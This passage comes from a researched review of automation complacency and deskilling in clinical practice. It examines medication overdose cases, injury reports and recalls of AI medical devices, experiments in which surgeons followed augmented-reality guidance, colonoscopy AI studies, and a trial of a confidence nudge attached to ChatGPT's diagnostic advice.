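In March of the same year, the medical director for IT at the children's hospital that treated Garcia published a commentary on a similar error. *A Weighty Mistake* (Bokser, 2013) describes a 17-month-old girl who came to an emergency department with an infection around the eye. She weighed 25 pounds, but the triage nurse recorded 25 kilograms. Based on that weight, the doctors prescribed 225 mg of the antibiotic clindamycin three times a day, twice the correct dose. The girl had taken four doses when her mother, a medical student, saw the weight on the discharge papers and telephoned. Apart from mild diarrhoea, the child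 was unharmed.

Bokser attributes the error to automation complacency. He thinks the clinicians trusted the computer-assisted calculation and probably did not review the weight. They had good evidence in front of them that the weight was wrong, since only about 2% of girls that age weigh more than 12.9 kg. But Bokser infers the clinicians' inattention from the result. One of them may have looked at 25 and found it plausible because it was the girl's correct weight in pounds.

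He recommends software that compares each weight with a growth chart as the nurse enters it. That check would have caught the error in the toddler's weight but not Garcia's overdose, which resulted from a correct weight and the wrong unit for the drug.

A death at DeKalb Medical, a hospital system in Georgia, shows how easily people can misidentify the cause. According to PSQH's *Case study*, a patient with dementia died after receiving 100 mg of amlodipine, a blood pressure drug, ten times the maximum daily dose. The doctor had failed to question another physician's error in the patient's file. A pharmacist reviewed the order and missed the overdose despite an alert from the medication system.

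DeKalb responded with reforms, many of which aimed to reduce overreliance on technology. Its chief nursing officer blamed checkboxes and drop-down lists that let staff carry out unsafe orders without thinking. That may describe the doctor's mistake, but the pharmacist did not act on a correct software alert. The pharmacy director told inspectors that pharmacists may override alerts by mistake because they receive so many false alarms. If so, training pharmacists to be more sceptical of the computer could have made the same death more likely.

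Staff can also give an obviously excessive dose without any prompting from a machine. In a case history on PSNet, AHRQ's patient-safety website, a nurse misread a correct electronic order for 800 mg of intravenous phenytoin as 8,000 mg. To assemble that dose, the nurse took 32 vials from three dispensing machines and used two infusion bags and an extra line. The patient died several minutes after the infusion.

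This death weakens the common view that only trust in a computer could have led the nurse in the Garcia case to unwrap 39 tablets for one patient. The nurse in the phenytoin case did something just as laborious after a simple misreading, and continued even though each new vial was another sign of the error. The size of an overdose is therefore not evidence of automation bias.

The diltiazem case that ISMP reported involved a wrong drug, not a wrong dose, but it is better evidence because the nurse knowingly followed the cabinet's screen over a colleague's handwritten record. Few case histories show someone choosing so directly between a machine's information and a person's.

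### A nurse who refused to follow an alert

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes a contrary case. Adam Hart, a nurse of 14 years at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, recalls an emergency from a few years earlier. An elderly woman had just arrived with dangerously low blood pressure when the hospital's electronic system showed a sepsis alert. The charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required.

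Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, so she could not easily get rid of extra fluid, and he warned that it might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, but Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

The story rests on Hart's account. The hospital would not comment on a specific case, but said it views AI as a tool that supports its staff's judgment. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026) adds no independent evidence, because its only source is the same article. The entry describes the alert as "purportedly" the work of an AI system and names no developer. It uses the article's publication date, 17 February 2026, in place of a missing incident date. It also lists patients among those allegedly harmed by the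 system, although its title describes the danger as averted, so a count of injuries based on that field would include this near miss.

Even if Hart's account is fully accurate, the software may not have been wrong. Low blood pressure is a reason to suspect sepsis, and the woman may have had it. The standard treatment was dangerous because her kidneys could not cope with it.

It is also unclear whether the charge nurse trusted the alert. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that roughly half of the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team are false positives, yet policy requires bedside staff to evaluate each one. (Kaiser said that decisions remain with its care teams and that it tests the systems rigorously.) A nurse who is required to respond may follow an alert they think is wrong, and an observer who saw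 only the response could mistake obedience for automation bias.

Hart and Levitt both doubted what they had been asked to do. But Hart could see a specific reason for his doubt and explain it to others, while Levitt had only a sense that the number was large. Hart also had a physician within earshot, whereas the person Levitt might have asked was busy.

### The search for a confirmed injury

Confirming an AI-driven dosing injury would require evidence that a learned model produced the wrong dose, that a clinician had the chance to stop it and did not, and that the dose injured the patient. No such case appeared in the histories above, in the AI Incident Database's entry on the sepsis alert, or in the published findings on AI-related reports from Pennsylvania. The search did not cover the database's other entries, recalls of dosing software, or court records, so a confirmed case may well exist.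 It also excluded reports about surgical devices, which raise different questions.

Even if a patient sued over a wrong dose, court records might not show what the software had recommended or why. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), Raj Ratwani, who directs a human-factors research centre at the US hospital group MedStar Health, says that contracts for electronic health records typically hold the vendor harmless and leave the liability with the hospital. He sees something similar happening with AI. A lawsuit could then focus on what the doctor or hospital did.

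### What Pennsylvania's hospitals reported

Pennsylvania is a good place to look for such errors because its licensed healthcare facilities must report every event that harms a patient or could do so (Ro, 2026, *Analysis of Serious Medication Error Events Reported to PA-PSRS in 2025*). The state's Patient Safety Authority received more than 300,000 reports in 2024. Rebecca Jones, who directs the authority's data research, says in the Betsy Lehman Center's *Rebecca Jones on recent trends in patient safety data* that about 4% of its reports concern serious events, meaning deaths or unexpected injuries that need further care. The rest involve no such injury and include errors that someone caught before they reached the patient.

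Taylor (2025), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events*, searched this database for events that AI had caused, prevented or detected. The findings, which the Patient Safety Authority (2025) also published in its October newsletter, come from what the authority calls "a limited sample" of reports. It does not give the sample's size, the share of reports that involved medication or injury, or the search method. It warns that analysts may overlook reports without the term "AI" or a product name, which suggests that the wording of reports strongly affected which ones were found.

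The reports mainly involved AI that predicted when patients would get out of bed, interpreted data from monitoring devices, read images or took dictation. None of these tasks is prescribing or dosing. In most reports, AI had helped prevent or detect a problem, for instance by finding something on an image that a person had missed. In many of the bed reports, the AI's prediction was correct but came too late for staff to reach the patient before the fall.

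In a few reports, AI had caused or contributed to the event. Some involved a misread image. In another, a new program for a monitoring device produced so many notifications that staff were reportedly late to identify an urgent finding, which resembles alert fatigue more than complacency.

The many favourable reports do not establish that AI prevents more errors than it causes. Jones gives the example of a radiologist who misses a fracture that the software then identifies. The disagreement is immediately visible and easy to report. If both miss the fracture, nobody can report the error until the patient returns in pain, and perhaps not even then.

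The authority's earlier work on conventional software produced firmer numbers. Becker's Hospital Review's *Study* covers the authority's search for events related to electronic health records. HealthExec's *EHRs blamed for hundreds of medication errors in Pennsylvania* covers a later analysis of medication errors to which health technology contributed.

| Type of event | Period | Reports | Harm |
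|---|---|---|---|
| Related to electronic health records | June 2004 to May 2012 | 3,099 | Temporary in 15, significant in 1 |
| Medication errors involving health technology | January to June 2016 | 889 | 8 patients |
| Involving AI | Findings published 2025 | Not given | Not given |

About 70% of the 889 medication errors (roughly 620) reached the patient, and about 1.3% of those caused recorded harm. Omitted doses, wrong doses and extra doses were the most common types. Bokser cites a similar pattern in 479 Pennsylvania reports of errors involving patients' weights, 67% of which reached the patient. Most wrong doses that reach patients cause no recorded injury, but when errors are numerous, the small share that do can still harm many patients. Contemporary Pediatrics' *What's the cause of 50% of pediatric safety errors?* describes five years of safety reports from three hospital systems,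 in which more than 100 events related to medication and the usability of electronic records harmed patients.

The rate of reporting rose steeply between the two analyses, from about 32 reports a month for all types of event to about 148 a month for medication errors alone. Hospitals had adopted much more software in the meantime, but the authority had also added questions to its reporting form about whether health technology contributed, as Healthcare Innovation's *PA Patient Safety Report* notes. The new questions probably account for some of the increase. In its 2025 newsletter, the authority asked staff to write "AI" and the product's name in the event description, which may similarly raise the count of AI errors without any change in their frequency.

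### Why reports miss AI errors and say little about attention

The person who files a report may not know that a device uses AI, or may know and not mention it. The Patient Safety Authority also describes a harder case, in which a clinician follows a poor AI recommendation and nobody identifies the mistake until much later. By then, few people would connect the patient's condition with the recommendation.

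Hospitals have begun adding ways to report AI's involvement. At the meeting Healthcare Innovation covered in March 2026, Nicoleta Economou, who leads AI evaluation at Duke Health, said Duke was adding an AI flag to its safety reports and bringing in clinical reviewers who understand the technology. MedStar has a similar mechanism, which Ratwani calls "a weak solution" because staff who run into a problem often blame something other than the AI.

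It is also unclear what staff should report. Jones asks whether a clinician disregarding an inappropriate recommendation counts as an event, and suspects that many clinicians see this as an ordinary part of working with AI. If hospitals record neither the bad recommendations that clinicians catch nor most of those they miss, researchers cannot calculate the share missed.

Complacency suppresses reports, because a person has to notice an error before reporting it. Ratwani cites simulations in which physicians answered patients' messages using AI-written drafts, and 75% of the physicians missed an error in the draft. On a ward, missed errors would go unreported unless someone else noticed them or the patient became ill. A fall in a hospital's reports of AI errors might therefore mean that the software has improved or that staff have stopped checking for errors.

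The authority's newsletter describes a silent failure involving alarms rather than drugs. One Sunday night a nurse realised that her pager was not receiving alarms for a patient with an irregular heartbeat. She sent test messages to her colleagues' pagers and found that none of them worked. The fault affected the whole hospital, but no other unit had reported it, because without a test a failed pager seems the same as one that has no alarms to deliver. Engineers had the system running again by 12:30 a.m.

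Reports also record what people did much more reliably than what they were attending to. The electronic record of Garcia's overdose would show that a nurse scanned a packet and gave the tablets, whether she had read the number and hesitated, as Levitt did, or never read it. This matters for prevention because an inattentive nurse would need something to draw her attention to the dose, while Levitt needed someone to ask. Her doubts are known from an interview with Wachter, which is limited evidence because she was looking back on a disaster and began to cry as she answered. At DeKalb, the explanation came from the pharmacy director, who spoke about pharmacists in general.

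### Overrides in ordinary practice

Software can automatically log each time a clinician overrides a medication alert, so override records do not depend on anyone noticing an error. In published studies, clinicians commonly override more than half of these alerts.

PSNet summarises a study of inpatients in which clinicians at one institution overrode nearly 340,000 alerts in three years, or about 310 a day. In the first half of 2016, all of Pennsylvania reported about five medication errors involving health technology a day. The two figures count different things, but the gap gives some idea of how few of the daily interactions between clinicians and software reach an incident database.

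In that study, nearly all overrides of alerts about duplicate drugs and allergies were appropriate, but most overrides of alerts about the patient's kidney function or age were not. The kidney and age alerts matter more for dosing, because weak kidneys or old age can make an ordinary dose too high. The hospital used an old ordering system that it had built itself, so the pattern may differ elsewhere. PSNet also notes that alerts of this kind have yet to improve clinical outcomes.

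Pharmacists have the same difficulty as prescribers. Drug Topics' *Effective Medication Alert Systems Require Optimization for Improvement* (2026) covers research in which pharmacists rated their satisfaction with alert systems as moderate for drug interaction checks and poor for checks for allergies and for conditions that rule out a drug. The article warns that excessive alerts make pharmacists more likely to miss a severe one, as the pharmacist at DeKalb did.

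Data on alert overrides measure distrust of software far better than complacency. An override is logged, but the log doesn't distinguish a dose accepted without checking from one accepted after careful thought. High override rates do show that clinicians don't simply defer to computers. In Garcia's case, the doctor dismissed a correct warning, and the nurse then accepted a scan that did not address her doubt.

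A count of overrides also doesn't measure how much benefit is lost, because that depends on how many correct alerts clinicians accept. Suppose software at two hospitals raises 100 alerts each about kidney function, and every alert the prescribers accept is correct. At the first hospital, prescribers override 80 alerts, 50 of them wrongly, so they override 50 of 70 correct alerts, or 71%. At the second, they override 40, 25 of them wrongly, so they override 25 of 85 correct alerts, or 29%. On the medical students' figures, a system that flags 90% of errors becomes no better than none when 46% of correct alerts are overridden, so such a system would be worth having only at the second hospital, even though more than 60% of overrides are inappropriate at both.

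## Evidence from AI-assisted surgery and endoscopy

Surgeons use software to show where an instrument is on a scan of the patient, label the anatomy around it or plan a route to a target. During a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, AI can draw a box around a possible polyp. The doctor sees both the software's output and the patient, and is supposed to notice when they don't match.

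A complacent surgeon would trust the instrument position shown by the navigation system without checking it against visible anatomy, and a complacent endoscopist would wait for the software to mark lesions and search the bowel wall less thoroughly. But surgeons often use navigation because they cannot see the anatomy clearly, so a surgeon who follows a wrong position may have had no way to catch the error. An injury alone is therefore not evidence of complacency.

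### Injuries reported with the TruDi navigation system

Ear, nose and throat surgeons use the TruDi Navigation System to track their instruments inside a patient's sinuses, which lie close to the brain and the carotid arteries. In 2021, about three years after the system went on the market, Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, announced that its software would use machine learning. Reuters' February 2026 investigation, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, compares the reports about the system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received before and after the change.

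| | Before machine learning | After machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Period | About 3 years | Late 2021 to November 2025 |
| Reports of malfunctions and injuries | 8 | At least 100 |
| Injuries reported | 1 | At least 10 |

All of these reports are unconfirmed. Most of the later injuries allegedly occurred when TruDi gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. One patient reportedly leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, and in another case the surgeon reportedly punctured the base of the skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

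Both stroke patients sued in Texas. Erin Ralph, who had sinus surgery in June 2022, alleges in a Dallas County court that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon. Her lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". The same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, operated on Donna Fernihough in May 2023. She alleges in federal court that Acclarent knew or should have known that the AI made the system less reliable, and that the company aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology before adding it.

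Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between TruDi or its AI and any alleged injury. Reuters could not verify the patients' claims, partly because a court order protects some of the records. Both suits were ongoing in February 2026.

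Neither suit establishes that the surgeon was complacent. If he did not know he was near the artery, he may have trusted the display over visible signs, or there may have been no visible signs. Fernihough's suit also alleges that the surgeon had warned Acclarent of unresolved issues before it added the AI, though Reuters could not determine whether he did. If he did, he had more reason than most surgeons to doubt the display.

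It is also uncertain whether machine learning produced the wrong positions. According to Acclarent, machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. Most of the injury reports concern the position of an instrument, which a navigation system has to display with or without machine learning. The new software could have interfered with that function, but the fault could equally lie in an older part of the system or in how staff set it up.

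### Why the rise in reports is hard to interpret

The two periods differ only slightly in length, so length alone cannot explain the increase. Reports rose from about 2.7 a year before the change to about 25 a year afterwards, roughly nine times as many. But if surgeons also used TruDi nine times as often, the rate per operation did not change. The FDA's reports do not include the number of operations that went well, so they cannot be used to calculate that rate.

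Reporting habits may have changed too. A new owner may apply different rules about what to report, and a lawsuit can prompt a report about an operation from years earlier. The FDA sometimes receives several reports of one incident, which inflates the count. The count also leaves out incidents that nobody recognises or reports.

One in eight reports involved an injury before the change and about one in ten afterwards, which gives no clear sign that the device became more dangerous. We would expect similar proportions if use or reporting had grown and nothing else had changed, but also if the device had failed more often in every way. Only one injury was reported before the change, which is too few for a reliable comparison.

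Investigators could learn more by linking each report to the software version in use and comparing the displayed position with the instrument's true position. To establish complacency, they would also need to know what the surgeon could see at the time and whether the surgeon checked it.

Reports about other AI devices have the same weaknesses. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports, filed between 2021 and October 2025, about devices on the FDA's list of AI products. At least 115 of them (about 8%) mention problems with software, algorithms or programming. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm and that no patient had been harmed. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but its review illustrates how far the number of reports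 can differ from the number of AI errors.

### Recalls of AI devices

A recall is firmer evidence of a fault, because someone has investigated the problem and acted on it. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) searched the FDA's recall database for 950 AI devices. They found 182 recalls, which involved 60 of the devices (6.3%). Of those recalls, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of the device's clearance for sale.

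The 43% is a share of recalls, not of devices. The researchers estimate that only 3.4% of the AI devices were recalled within a year of clearance. The recalled devices averaged three recalls each, with wide variation, so a few products could account for much of the total.

Lee and colleagues say the share of recalls that were early was about double that for all devices cleared through the same process. Some of this difference may be due to the age of the devices. They searched the database in November 2024, when a device cleared that spring could have had an early recall but not a late one. A sample of newer devices will therefore have a larger share of early recalls, even if the devices are no less safe. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that follow-up was limited for devices cleared after 2022.

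Manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to delayed or lost functions. Another 27 involved physical or biochemical hazards, which may have nothing to do with AI. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for factors such as specialty and type of manufacturer. The study is good evidence that some AI devices reach hospitals with faults for clinicians to catch. It has no data on how often clinicians caught them or whether the faults injured patients.

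### What surgeons miss while following guidance

*Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews four experiments that tested whether augmented reality guidance distracts surgeons from other things in front of them. This guidance superimposes images of the patient's anatomy on the surgeon's view. Inattentional blindness means failing to notice something visible but unexpected while concentrating on another task.

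In the earliest study, Dixon and colleagues (2013) asked 32 surgeons and trainees to steer a camera to a target inside a model of a head. Seventeen had an ordinary camera view, and the other 15 also saw outlines of structures such as the carotid arteries and optic nerves. The researchers had left a screw in the model and draped an optic nerve into the sinus to simulate a critical complication. The group with outlines steered more accurately, but only one of them noticed either object, compared with 12 in the other group.

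That difference is too large to be due to chance, though its size depends on how the researchers asked. When they asked whether anything seemed unusual, only four of the 32 participants said yes. The others who noticed an object mentioned it only when asked more specific questions, the last of which asked about the screw directly.

Later experiments varied the display and the task. Dixon's team (2014) compared guidance shown as an overlay with the same guidance on a second monitor. Marcus and colleagues tested 50 students and junior doctors who had never used an endoscope. Hughes-Hallett and colleagues had 73 surgeons and surgical residents watch a video of an operation.

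| Experiment | Object | Noticed without an overlay | Noticed with an overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon (2013) | Screw or displaced nerve | 12 of 17 | 1 of 15 |
| Dixon (2014) | Screw | 15 of 25 (guidance on second monitor) | 8 of 25 |
| Marcus | Surgical clip | 9 of 10 (no guidance); 4 of 10 (guidance on separate screen) | 10 of 30 |
| Hughes-Hallett | Swab at the edge of the view | 7 of 24 | 12 of 49 |

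The attention needed to follow guidance may matter more than where it appears, since the overlay does not seem to cause misses merely by covering things up. Hughes-Hallett's participants had no equipment to steer, and an overlay made little difference to what they noticed. Counting the movements of two instruments made much more difference. Only 3 of the 39 people who counted noticed the swab, compared with 16 of the 34 who simply watched. In Marcus's experiment, guidance on a separate screen seemed to distract people about as much as an overlay did, although each group had only ten people.

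This makes it difficult to say where guidance should go. *Utility of optical see-through head mounted displays in augmented reality-assisted surgery* warns that even a perfectly aligned overlay can distract from important events, and suggests putting guidance beside the surgical view. *Augmented reality for minimally invasive spinal surgery* warns that a separate screen makes surgeons look away from the patient. In Dixon's second experiment, more participants noticed the screw when they used a separate screen, but hardly anyone in either group noticed the displaced nerve.

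None of the four experiments tested complacency directly, because the guidance was correct and participants missed things it was never meant to show. Their misses resemble those in the 1993 flight simulation, where people monitored well until they had other tasks. A surgeon concentrating on the display might overlook anatomy that would reveal an error in the displayed position, but testing this would require secretly shifting that position by a few millimetres. The overlays also did not use AI, though a surgeon following a machine-learned route would have the same competing demands on attention.

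### Unaided colonoscopy before and after AI

Colonoscopy lets researchers measure doctors' performance in real patients. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and remove them. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one, and higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detecting AI in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. The system then switched on or off automatically according to the date, so doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others. The researchers looked back at diagnostic colonoscopies from about three months before and about three months after the AI was introduced. Each of the 19 doctors had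 performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per examination did not change. The study did not follow patients to see whether more developed cancer.

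A trial of the same software had found that it raised adenoma detection by about 20% in relative terms, which would have taken the Polish doctors' rate from 28.4% before AI to about 34%. With AI, they reached only 25.3%. So whatever lowered detection in examinations without AI seems to have affected those with AI as well. Doctors who had become less skilled or less thorough would produce this pattern, but so would patients with fewer adenomas.

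The mix of patients probably changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists for diagnostic examinations. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, not counting the first 100 at each centre after AI was introduced. Patients whose symptoms had allowed them to wait may have had fewer adenomas, and the reason for referral was unknown for 37% of the unaided examinations. The doctors may also have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel.

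The five women among the 19 endoscopists account for about two-thirds of the overall fall, although they did only about a quarter of the unaided examinations. Their rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be due to chance. There is no obvious reason why AI would affect women more. The women's fall may partly reflect regression to the mean, because a small group with an unusually high rate in one period is likely to have a lower one in the next whatever happens. Budzyń and colleagues raise the same possibility for the centres with the highest initial rates.

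If the decline is real and AI caused it, it also casts doubt on trials that seem to favour AI. A trial at these centres would have compared 25.3% with AI to 22.4% without it and shown a gain of 2.9 percentage points, although both figures were below the original 28.4%. The same problem could affect any experiment in which the same people work with and without an aid, including the prescribing simulation with medical students. If working with alerts made the students less careful in the scenarios without them, the simulation exaggerated the benefit of correct alerts.

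### Replies and later studies

In one published reply, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept that doctors' performance changed but dispute that this is a reason to use less AI. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and give more attention to others, such as exposing hidden areas of the bowel. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori respond that their study is hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real.

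A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find a deskilling effect. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use, and measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

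| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio comparing the last period with the first was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish figure of 0.69 is below this range, so a loss of that size is unlikely to have persisted in Norway. The evidence is weaker for the inexperienced group, because they were still learning during the roughly two-year trial and ordinary improvement could have hidden some loss. Three of them also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period.

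Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish and Norwegian results could both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on some days during the period when researchers measured their unaided work. The effect might fade once the AI is removed. The studies also measured different outcomes. Detection of advanced adenomas did not decline in Poland, so the doctors there may mainly have missed small growths, which the Norwegian measure excludes.

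A three-year study by Taishi Okumura's team matches the Polish situation more closely, because its 53 doctors had AI for some patients and not for others. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors with high initial detection rates kept improving in their unaided examinations, and those with low initial rates showed no significant change. This counts against a general decline, although three years of practice could have offset a modest one. AI may even help beginners learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with computer-aided detection later had better quality measures in independent colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

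The benefit of AI in routine colonoscopy is also modest. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, an analysis of about 17,600 colonoscopies, found a detection rate of 29.5% with AI and 27.3% without it. The gain was mainly in very small adenomas, and the rate for advanced ones was about the same (5.6% and 5.7%).

HMP Global Learning Network reports on a conference abstract in which 0.11% of patients in the "AI era" developed bowel cancer 6 to 36 months after a colonoscopy, compared with 0.21% of earlier patients. Like the Polish study, this is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes over time could explain the difference. The abstract's records also show advanced adenomas in fewer than one in 500 colonoscopies, compared with about one in 18 in the routine-practice analysis, so the records probably omit most of these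 growths.

### Lost skill or less effort

A complacent doctor searches less carefully because the AI is on, while a deskilled doctor would do worse even when trying hard with the AI off. Complacency in the strict sense cannot explain the fall in unaided detection in Poland, because the doctors had no AI to rely on during those procedures.

But the fall in adenoma detection seems unlikely to reflect lost skill either. The doctors had an average of 27.6 years of experience, had used AI for only about three months, and still examined patients without it on alternate days. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that reliance on AI may have left doctors less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they worked without it. In this explanation, doctors got used to making less effort on days with AI and carried that habit over to the days without it.

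Eye tracking offers some support for such a habit. In the same correspondence as van de Sande and colleagues, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the bowel wall when AI was on. Levartovsky and Kopylov infer that the doctors were waiting for the software's marks instead of searching systematically. The doctors may instead have been searching more efficiently, since a box on the screen marks where to look. But the doctors also mistook normal tissue for polyps more often with AI, which is harder to explain by efficiency.

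Researchers could test whether doctors have lost skill or only become less thorough by asking them to find every polyp in recorded colonoscopies before and after months of AI use. Doctors who had lost skill would miss more polyps the second time, even though the test demanded their full attention, while those who had only become less thorough would probably do as well as before. For the less thorough doctors, a reminder to search carefully might be enough to restore their performance with patients.

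It is not known whether the same thing happens with dosing. The literature search for *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI in only one study, the Polish one. A prescriber who has used dosing software for years might choose worse doses when the system is down, either because they have lost knowledge or because they are used to leaving the calculation to the computer. Researchers could start by comparing prescribers' unaided doses before a hospital adopts such software with their doses during later outages, although an outage also removes the alerts and records that prescribers use for everything else.

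## Trials of measures to make clinicians check AI advice

Hospitals can try to reduce complacency by changing how software presents its advice or by training the people who use it. These measures may help clinicians tell right advice from wrong, or may only make them accept less of both. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a study of dermatologists, distinguishes trust, the belief that the system is reliable, from appropriate reliance, which means using the AI's advice in line with its accuracy. A warning can reduce trust without making reliance more appropriate.

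### Better judgment and general scepticism

In a hypothetical example, a dosing tool makes 1,000 recommendations. A clinician makes an error by accepting a wrong recommendation or rejecting a right one.

| Invented figures | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Errors if 100 are wrong | Errors if 500 are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 90% | 60% | 150 | 350 |
| Measure that adds scepticism | 80% | 40% | 220 | 300 |
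| Measure that improves judgment | 90% | 40% | 130 | 250 |

The measure that adds scepticism divides the odds that clinicians accept advice by 2.25, whether the advice is right or wrong, so they get no better at telling the two apart. If 100 recommendations are wrong, clinicians accept 20 fewer of them but reject 90 more right ones. If half are wrong, as in many experiments, the same measure reduces total errors. A trial with many planted errors can therefore make general scepticism look like better judgment.

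General scepticism may still be worthwhile for some drugs. In the example with 100 wrong recommendations, it does more good than harm if accepting a wrong dose is more than 4.5 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That is plausible for chemotherapy, where a doctor who doubts a correct dose may lose only a few minutes phoning the pharmacist.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that giving radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. A measure that made these radiologists more sceptical would worsen this mistake. The researchers conclude that, unless radiologists can correct such mistakes, it is usually better to assign a case to either the radiologist or the AI than to have them work together.

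### A nudge with a traffic light

In a preprint posted on 2 June 2026, Qazi and colleagues reported a trial of a behavioural nudge, a change in how information appears that is meant to influence a decision without restricting it. They randomised 72 physicians with training in AI to work with or without the nudge. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. The researchers had deliberately put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations.

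The nudge had two components. At the top of the panel with the recommendation, physicians saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests. Below this, they saw a numerical rating of the recommendation for that case and a coloured signal. The rating was the average from three language models, which the trial's registry entry lists as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and GPT-5.1. According to Qazi and colleagues' registered plan, the colours had these meanings:

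- Red meant that the models' average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- Orange meant that it was above that level but below 100%.
- Green meant that all three models were 100% confident. The usual AI safety warning stayed on the screen.

The control group saw the same recommendations without either component. Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the answers for the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

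Physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without it (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is good evidence that the nudge helped in this trial, though the interval includes a benefit too small to matter much. In the earlier Pakistani trial, errors in three of six recommendations lowered the reasoning score by 14.0 points, so the nudge may recover about half of that loss. But the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and different doctors, and the later one had no group that received error-free advice.

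Qazi and colleagues' abstract does not report whether physicians with the nudge also rejected correct advice more often. It gives only one overall difference in scores, which could combine very different effects on cases with correct advice and cases with flawed advice. For example, the nudge could have raised scores by about 15 points where the advice was flawed and left them unchanged where it was correct, or raised them by about 20 points where it was flawed and lowered them by 5 where it was correct. If the second possibility is right, the nudge would lower average scores wherever fewer than about 20% of recommendations were wrong, and a hospital would be unlikely to buy a tool that was wrong that often.

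The nudge's two components should affect this balance differently. The first, ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests, is the same figure for every patient, so it can only change how much a physician trusts the advice in general. The second, the coloured signal, varies by case and can direct attention to the recommendations most likely to be wrong. The trial tested the two together, so how much each contributed to the 7.6 points is unknown.

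The signal may also have worked better in the trial than it would in a hospital. The researchers inserted the errors into ChatGPT's advice, and a language model that can produce the right answer can detect such a change. If ChatGPT made its own mistake, the other two models might make it too, because they were trained on much of the same text. GPT-5.1 would be rating advice much like its own. All three might then assign high confidence to a wrong recommendation, and a green signal would discourage the physician from checking it.

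Under the rule for green, most correct recommendations will carry an orange signal if the models seldom report complete confidence, and physicians may learn to ignore that signal, as they ignore medication alerts. The registered plan included comparing the nudge's effect across the colours, which would help show whether physicians distinguished between them.

The trial enrolled more than the planned 50 or so participants but was still small. All of the physicians had at least ten hours of training in using language models, and they had about 75 minutes for six cases in a supervised session. Doctors who see the same traffic-light signal hundreds of times a week may respond differently.

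### Deciding before seeing the advice

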